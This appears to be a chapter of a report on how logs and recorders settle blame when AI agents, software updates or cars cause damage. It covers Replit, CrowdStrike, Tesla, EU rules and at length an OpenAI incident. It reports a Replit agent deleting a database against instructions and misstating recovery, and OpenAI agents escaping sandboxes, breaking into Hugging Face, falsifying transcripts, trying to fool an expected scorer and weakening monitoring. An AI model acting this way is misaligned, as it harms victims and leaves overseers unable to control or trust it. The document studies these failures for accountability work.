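People don't always argue about blame when an agent destroys data. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission.

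Lemkin could read the conversation as it happened, and he posted screenshots online. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, so that an agent working on the code could not reach live data.

The transcript was good evidence of the instruction and the command, but the agent's own account of the damage was wrong. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but Replit's rollback feature worked when he tried it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after a query came back empty. That explanation closely resembles the invented billing case, in which an empty table preceded a deletion, but it is only a self-report.

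The open transcript may have helped prevent a dispute, because Replit could hardly deny that the agent had ignored a clear instruction. But Masad had other reasons to accept fault. A refund was cheap, the data was recoverable, and a quick apology probably did less harm to Replit's reputation than an argument with a well-known customer. Amazon had more at stake, since it sells Kiro to AWS customers and plans to spend about $200 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure. The transcript is therefore not the only possible reason the two companies responded differently.

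### Delta and CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike went to court over an outage even though its technical cause was public. On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike published a detailed analysis less than three weeks later. The update relied on 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the list and crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st position.

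Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at more than $500 million. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. Delta said that CrowdStrike had not tested the update properly and had installed it without permission, since Delta had turned off automatic updates. Delta took longer to recover than other airlines, which CrowdStrike blamed on Delta's old technology. CrowdStrike also argued that the contract limited what it owed.

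In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to proceed against CrowdStrike with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and with a narrower version of its fraud claim. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable.

CrowdStrike and Delta disagreed over what CrowdStrike should have done before releasing the update that crashed the computers, whether Delta had authorised it, how much of the delay Delta itself caused, and who should pay. They had little reason to argue about which update caused the crash. Delta's recovery logs could show which systems stayed down and why, and CrowdStrike's release records could show what it tested. But no log could determine how much testing a careful company should do, or whether a limit on liability applies to gross negligence.

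The published analysis may still have saved the two sides months of work on expert evidence about why the computers crashed. Counting lawsuits would not show this benefit, because a dispute can become narrower and cheaper without ending.

### Whether a failure has a single cause

Many people who study accidents would object to asking for "the cause" of any of these outages. Richard Cook, a doctor and safety researcher, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a disaster usually requires several faults to combine, none of them sufficient on its own. Because such systems always contain some faults, an investigator looking back from a disaster will always find something to call the root cause. Cook thought the choice reflected a social need to blame something specific more than it reflected how the failure happened.

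Microsoft named three contributing factors in the November outages, and Bedford named three elements. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations were pushing increasingly complex systems to run faster and more cheaply while cutting tests, cross-checks and safeguards. A log of one router installation would not show how those decisions had accumulated.

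Many software companies respond to this problem with blameless reviews. John Allspaw, then an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in 2012, and Google later recommended it in its book on running reliable services. After an outage, the people involved explain what they did, what they could see and what they expected to happen, and the company promises not to punish them for honest mistakes. The group then writes a timeline, lists the conditions that contributed and assigns repairs. The reasoning is that people who fear punishment will leave out details the company needs to fix the conditions that led to the mistake.

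A log that ties every action to a responsible person could become less informative if managers used it to decide whom to dismiss. Engineers might do risky work outside the recorded system or give vaguer reasons for their approvals. Amazon says it reviews incidents collectively to learn from them, under a process called Correction of Error. Quinn praises AWS for owning its ordinary failures, but argues that its public response changed when AI was involved and that it blamed its engineers to protect its AI tools. Quinn is openly hostile to that response, but publicly blaming "user error" is odd for a company that practises blameless review.

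Blamelessness also does less to improve the evidence from an agent than from an engineer. A frightened engineer may tell the truth once the threat of dismissal is gone, but Replit's agent faced no such threat and its statement about the backups was still wrong. Vendors do have something to lose, so a promise not to sue might persuade one to share traces that it would otherwise keep private.

Cook's objection is a good reason not to design a log with a single "cause" field. It is a weaker objection to tracing causes in general, because an investigator can record several causes and grade each one using Chockler and Halpern's method. In the Kiro case, the causes might include the agent's choice of repair, the broad role and the absence of peer review. If all three were necessary for the outage, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1, and Amazon could fix all of them without first choosing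 between "AI error" and "user error".

Giving everything a grade of 1 doesn't show what to repair first. The list can also grow indefinitely, because the outage depended on somebody adopting Kiro and somebody setting staffing levels. Investigators still have to decide where to stop, and a party under suspicion will prefer a list that includes other people's decisions. The log can at least make some omissions harder if it records the safeguards that were missing or failed, as well as the action that got past them.

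The same record can serve different purposes in a blameless review and a lawsuit. Even if Delta and CrowdStrike had each held an excellent review and fixed every contributing fault, they would still have disagreed about the $500 million.

### The outages nobody argued about

Most of these cases are well known because people argued about them, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often better records prevent disputes. A newspaper is unlikely to write about an outage if an engineer finds the fault in a log and apologises to the customer.

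Studying only disputed outages can hide a link between good logs and fewer disputes. Suppose 100 companies each have one outage, and half of them keep good logs. Disputes follow 5 of the 50 outages at companies with good logs and 25 of the 50 at the others, so the dispute rate is 10% with good logs and 50% without. Someone who studied only the 30 disputed outages would find the 5 companies that had disputes despite good logs, but would miss the 45 that had good logs and no dispute.

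Press coverage adds another bias. Quinn could not recall AWS ever demanding a newspaper correction over a routine outage, but it demanded one when the Financial Times blamed AI. Outages in which an agent's role is disputed may therefore be overrepresented among those that become public, even if agents cause only a small share of failures.

One case, the Delta lawsuit, is enough to show that publishing a technical cause does not always end a dispute. Likewise, the argument between Duffy and L3Harris shows that having logs does not guarantee agreement about access to them. To estimate how often logs help, researchers would need incidents collected before anyone knew which ones would become disputes. Amazon's Correction of Error files would be a much better sample than news reports, since the company says it reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers.

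## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an investigation with full transcripts

Outsiders had no log against which to check Amazon's account of the Kiro outage. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside investigators read more than a thousand agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts answered some questions that people would otherwise have had to guess at, but finding the answers took a lot of work even with such a detailed record.

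### The break-in

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into software through a given flaw. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. The agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software, and later reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

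Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible, and it announced this the next day.

### Three visits to OpenAI

OpenAI then invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They visited the company three times, for six days in total, and reported on the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.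 METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to read the material.

The first datasets were incomplete. During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That method could easily miss agents whose part in the attack was less obvious. To check, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the transcripts included the authors of only three. When OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack, it found the authors of 25%.

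For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search meant to catch every agent that had used the board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators could now trace 93 out of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a likely author. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so they had a record of only a little over 90% of that activity.

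The fuller data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of the records. Other investigators could use the same sampling test when one side in a dispute chooses which records to hand over. The test requires two overlapping records, such as messages and transcripts, so that investigators can use one to find gaps in the other.

### Who took part, and when

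Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. The investigators also traced which agents had assigned work to which. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. No person had set up this delegation chain, and the investigators could reconstruct it only because they had both the messages and the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

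The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which made it harder to put events in order. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them by finding moments when an agent had happened to see the current time and spacing the actions between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at action 100 and 15:00 at action 160, they would place action 130 at 14:30. They checked the method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls and found the estimates quite accurate in most cases.

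The investigators could not tell from the transcripts why a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. A transcript records what an agent did and saw, so it may not show why the software running the agent shut it down. An investigator needs that software's logs to find out. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked OpenAI in a letter whether the investigators had received unrestricted access to such logs and, if not, why.

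### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the benchmark's tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

The order of events supports them. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the required answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained the wrong way. They hoped that records of other runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

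An investigator with only a list of commands would probably have agreed with OpenAI, since the agents did download private benchmark files. Only the reasoning in the transcripts showed that the agents already had the answers and were worried about the scorer.

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI also reports that agents tried to trick the evaluator, and 700 agents may not all have had the same motive. But the accounts suggest different fixes. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI should guard the answers better. If they wanted to fool a scorer that didn't exist, OpenAI should also examine how agents expect to be judged.

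Self-reports are usually weak evidence of a cause, but the agents' reasoning is stronger evidence here because they wrote it while they worked, before anyone asked them to explain themselves, and because it matches what they did. Later investigators may have less of this reasoning to read. Blumenthal pointed out that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable".

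### Too much to read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The $400,000 comes to about $300 per transcript, although it also covered the message board and repeated searches.

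The investigators call these AI readers "often-unreliable", which fits the poor scores of AI judges on long logs. One reader left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check.

Bias may have been a bigger problem than carelessness. In one case, an agent in the attack submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader to review the episode, it suggested that the first reader might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

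GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were relying on a model to report on copies of itself. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have. Checking the transcripts with another company's model as well would have been useful, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to show them to a competitor's model.

The results also depended on what the investigators asked. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, but a later search specifically for tampering found them. Even so, Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI readers.

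### Records within the agents' reach

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The changes the investigators found were small, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer they expected, and they seldom wrote about deceiving people. So an agent may try to falsify a log simply because it believes the log will affect its score. This matters for log design because many companies will want to use the same log both to score agents and to investigate them.

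OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contain false entries, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the graders and monitors use a different copy. Neither report explains the discrepancy, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

An agent's actions should be recorded where the agent cannot alter the record. Some agents edited log files in their own workspaces, but this did not change the transcripts, because a separate mechanism recorded those. The message board was less secure because it was part of a service that the agents had broken into. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access. The investigators saw no sign that agents had successfully deleted messages, but they could not rule it out.

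Keeping a record outside the agents' workspaces also protects it from accidents. Some workspaces were reset during the runs, which erased the record of an estimated 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. A copy sent elsewhere as each action happened would have survived.

Tamper-evident logging would have exposed later edits to the board. To catch an entry that was false from the start, an investigator needs a second record from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the server that received its command.

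An agent's own account of what it did is weaker evidence than any of these records, so an investigator should check it against a log. According to an October 2026 ABC News report, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face had a second record of this kind, a log of more than 17,000 events described in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company also analysed this log with AI agents. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that most of the attacking agent's actions had failed, and that whenever it sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. This is better evidence of caution than an agent's statement that it meant no harm, because it comes from the victim's side.

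But Hugging Face's log did not contain the agents' instructions or reasoning. OpenAI had both but did not know that its agents had broken into anything. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing details. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match is strong evidence because each company had collected its evidence separately.

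| Source | Evidence | What it shows best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Who took part, in what order and why | Almost nothing before 7 July or after 13 July |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, staff and training runs | Earlier warnings and the effects of training | Outsiders can't check most of it |
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 events | What the agents did on its systems | The agents' instructions and reasoning |

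OpenAI's report covers a longer period than the outside investigation and shows that the company had several warnings. An internal team noticed message board activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

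OpenAI had much of the evidence it needed before the attack, but nobody had put it together. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks the agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when it made this claim, so the claim may overstate how well the monitoring will handle new incidents.

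OpenAI is also the only source on how the behaviour arose, because the outside investigators did not examine training. It reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings in ways OpenAI did not intend, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run. This helps explain the attack and places some of the cause with OpenAI.

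Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the exact prompt it gave the agents out of its report. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, but don't quote the wording either. Without it, outsiders can't judge how clear the instructions were.

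### What OpenAI allowed

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to investigate. The questions did not cover the agents' use of message boards during training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out replay with that model. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents were thinking when they joined the attack, but could not test whether the agents would still have joined if, for example, every task had been possible.

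OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, which lets readers judge the limits of the findings.

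The investigators also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this conflict of interest affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, but the conflict is a good reason to trust the report's numbers more than its praise for OpenAI.

Within two weeks of publication, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose this. The investigators had good evidence that they held nearly all the activity on one message board during one week, but their sampling test could not detect posts on boards missing from the data they were given.

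### Legal powers or voluntary access

Representative Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs, and that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. His letter listed unanswered questions, including what had happened to the data and credentials the agents took. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and objected to OpenAI's redactions. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Fortune, compared the terms to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage.

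Their remedies rely on legal force. Blumenthal wants a law requiring independent audits. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports a proposal for a federal agency that could compel AI companies to provide documents and testimony. Such an agency could have asked about May as well as July, demanded the prompt, and questioned staff the company would rather not put forward. It could also write a harsh report without risking its access to the next incident.

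METR has argued that companies should voluntarily grant broader access. Under its proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would track all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI met only part of this standard, but Wijk and colleagues still call it an "excellent precedent".

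They have some reason to, since OpenAI invited them back twice after they complained about gaps, collected the larger dataset at their request, and let them publish four weeks after they agreed on terms. A company facing a legal inquiry might have its lawyers review every transcript first. But even with OpenAI's goodwill, the investigators got no further than 13 July and could not insist on going further.

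The two approaches could be combined. Outside researchers could start quickly by agreement with the company, and an agency could follow up on whatever the company withheld. But an agency can only compel a company to hand over records that exist. Even if an agency had ordered OpenAI to hand over every transcript, it would still have had to estimate when the agents acted and find a way to read all the transcripts.

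## Recorders and record-keeping duties in cars, aircraft and law

Governments can require companies to create a record before anything goes wrong. They have done this for aircraft for decades and for cars more recently, and the European Union will soon do it for some AI systems.

### The recorder in an ordinary car

An event data recorder is a small memory, usually in the computer that controls the airbags. In a crash it saves the last few seconds of data, such as the car's speed, the positions of the accelerator and brake, whether the driver wore a seat belt, and how sharply the car slowed on impact.

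Carmakers first installed these recorders voluntarily. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006), a rule from the US road safety regulator, then set common requirements for accuracy, crash survival and data retrieval. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) lengthened the recording from 5 seconds, with two readings a second, to 20 seconds with ten, raising the number of readings of each measurement from about 10 to about 200. According to the Federal Register (2026), the change applies to a quarter of each manufacturer's applicable vehicles in the year from September 2028, and to the rest over the following three years.

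A recording's length affects what people can prove. In a 5-second recording, a driver who ignored the road for 15 seconds looks the same as one who ignored it for 5.

The UN regulation on these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, does not cover the car's identification number, its location, any information about the driver, or the date and time. This protects privacy, but investigators need other evidence to connect a recording to a particular crash.

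This design works poorly for agents. A crash is a clear signal to save the data, but a silent failure gives no signal, and the step that caused the damage may come long before it. In the billing case, a recorder that kept only the last 20 seconds would have saved the delete command but probably not the empty table that led to it.

### Recording whether the car or the person was driving

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention and prompt the driver to take over when necessary. It requires a separate recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which logs changes of control whether or not the car crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises UN guidance that calls for sensor data around a collision and a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it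 was designed for, or starts a fallback response.

The closest existing example of built-in attribution is car software that logs each change of control as it happens, so an investigator doesn't have to infer the change from tyre marks and the driver's memory.

Even a perfect record of control may not settle who was at fault. Suppose the system asked the driver to take over at 10:04:10, the driver did so at 10:04:16, and the car crashed two seconds later. The log would show that the driver was in control at impact, but the driver's lawyer could cite the same log to argue that nobody can take in a traffic situation in two seconds.

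Officials have become more cautious about what the recorder is for. Slides published by the ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, quote an earlier UN document that called for data good enough to "establish the cause of any crash". By 2022 a UN working party had agreed that the main aims were to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, people could also use the data to decide liability, but this was not the primary goal.

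The regulation also didn't settle who could get the data. OICA, the carmakers' international association, pointed out in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that Regulation 157 had no common rules on availability, access and retrieval, and that some countries wanted extra data such as location. The UN has since been writing a broader regulation for automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on which data the recorder should store for monitoring safety and investigating incidents. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in 2026 the working group moved its recorder guidance into annexes to that regulation, with two items still to resolve.

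An agent's log needs a similar distinction between agent and person, but the two often share control. When an engineer approves a command that an agent wrote, a log that allowed only "agent" or "person" would omit one of them.

None of these rules and working papers measured whether recorders reduce claims, lawsuits or settlement times. During the American phase-in, from late 2028, some new cars will record 20 seconds of data while others still record 5, so insurers could compare how often claims for each group go to court. Manufacturers will choose which models comply first, so the comparison would have to account for differences between the models and their drivers. For now, the evidence on disputes comes from individual cases. In the best-documented one, a company held the data and failed to produce it.

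### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and looked down for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. It can steer and control speed but requires the driver to supervise, so Regulation 157 does not cover it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

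Within about three minutes, the car packed its camera and sensor data into a "collision snapshot" and sent it to Tesla's servers, according to a timeline drawn from the trial transcript by Electrek (2025), an electric vehicle site highly critical of Tesla's conduct. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. For years Tesla said it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker, who found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the memory. He also found a message confirming that Tesla had received the upload.

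Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. An engineer from the Autopilot team had testified that somebody had probably deleted the server copy, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's claim. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data, but ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for what they had spent on recovering it.

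The recovered data resolved part of the dispute about the crash, but not all of it. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, distances it would cover in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video showed McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car failed to warn McGee the road was ending. Both could be right, since an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road well before the car detected the other vehicle.

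The two sides disagreed about who had been driving. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee had been, because he had kept his hands on the wheel and overridden the cruise control with the accelerator for at least 20 seconds. Tesla also counted an audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. A 5-second recording would have covered at most a quarter of the time McGee was overriding the cruise control, and even a 20-second recording could have missed some of the warnings. A single field that named either "system" or "person" as the driver would not have shown that Autopilot was on while McGee controlled the speed.

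In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million for its share of the compensation. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

The missing data may have cost Tesla more than the crash data did. In its motion, Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data, and that the plaintiffs' main expert had told the press that jurors saw the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. By Tesla's account, the judge ruled that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs present it as a sign that Tesla knew its product was at fault. Tesla is an interested party, and nobody can be sure what influenced the jurors, but both sides agree that who had the data, and when, became a large dispute of its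 own.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying the evidence "more than supports" it. The case is pending before a federal appeals court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). In July, the Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla, as did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

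A second copy of the data saved the plaintiffs' case, along with a receipt that the other side had not thought to control. The plaintiffs were lucky, and the hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract such data today. A customer could arrange a similar receipt in advance, rather than rely on luck, by asking an agent's vendor to anchor its log with an outside party. Physical evidence can also disappear for mundane reasons. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask their insurers to put a wrecked car on hold until somebody has worked out what happened.

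Prompt access to the data might not have prevented a lawsuit. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when the Tesla Model S he was driving hit a fire engine at 70 mph on a Californian motorway. Data from the wreck showed that Autopilot had been engaged about 12 minutes before the crash. His family argued that Tesla's advertising had led him to trust the system too much, and Tesla replied that he had ignored its warnings. The data could not show what he had believed about the system. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the parties settled in September 2026 on confidential terms.

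### Why air accident investigators leave blame to others

Large aircraft carry a flight data recorder, which keeps at least 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and control positions. They also carry a cockpit voice recorder, which keeps the last two hours of sound, or 25 hours on many newer aircraft. Investigators use both under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and expressly rules out apportioning blame or liability.

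The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives. The investigators take custody of the recorders, so neither the airline nor the manufacturer decides what to release. Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation, partly so that crews will keep speaking freely. US federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as evidence, but they can use much of the factual material its investigators gathered.

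This arrangement leaves blame to the courts. After an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers recovered its recorders from the seabed in 2011, and French investigators published their final report in 2012. Air France and Airbus still went on trial in 2022. By then they had an independent account of the flight, and the court had to decide whether either company had committed a crime.

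The NTSB also investigates some road crashes, and its findings show the value of having a neutral party read the recorded data. After a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the board found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). In Benavides, the jury heard a similar claim from the defendant, so it had much more reason to doubt it.

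Neutral custody of the records would transfer well to agents, and so would separating the technical report from the decision about who pays. The outside investigation at OpenAI kept the report separate from that decision, but its records were not in neutral custody because the company chose which ones to supply. Investigating every failure as thoroughly as an air accident would not transfer, because serious air accidents are rare enough for a team to spend a year on each, while agents fail all the time and usually do little damage. A government could reasonably investigate an attack by 700 agents this way, but not every lost billing report.

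### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment, education and access to essential services. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for a deployer, an organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

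None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The general start date was originally 2 August 2026.

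The amendments did not change the wording of the three articles, but they let the European Union limit specific requirements for AI in regulated products where other product law gives equal or better protection. The requirements it can limit are in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the duty to build in logging and the provider's duty to keep the logs, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which requirements it will limit.

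These duties probably would not apply to the agent in the billing case, since repairing a company's billing software is not on the high-risk list. They would help with an agent that screened job applicants, but Article 12 requires only that the log record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. Except for some biometric systems, it does not specify which fields to record, so a provider could plausibly comply with a log that omitted the approver or the delegation chain.

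Six months is also a short time in a legal dispute. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person can have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A provider that deleted its logs after seven months could comply with the AI Act and still have no logs when a claim arrived.

### The Product Liability Directive

Those new rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The previous directive still covers older products. The new one treats software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It holds manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not negligent. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are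 entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The company in the billing case could not use the directive to recover its losses, because only natural persons can claim under it. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If the deleted environment also held a customer's private photographs, the customer could sue the agent's vendor, but would have to prove that the agent was defective, that the photographs were lost, and that the defect caused the loss.

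A customer would struggle to prove this alone. If the customer presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the directive requires the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. This would matter a great deal with agents, because a vendor could otherwise comply by handing over transcripts of several million tokens each.

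The directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
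- It presumes a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

The table applies these rules to the claim over the photographs.

| State of the log | The customer's position | The vendor's position |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor discloses a full log | Can show the delete command and the missing approval, but has to argue that a safe agent would not have acted this way | Can argue that the agent followed its instructions and met reasonable expectations |
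| The vendor has a log but withholds it | The court presumes a defect, and probably causation too | Has to disprove both without using its best evidence |
| Nobody kept a log | Can argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction, or that proof is excessively difficult | Has nothing to withhold, but also little with which to disprove a presumption |

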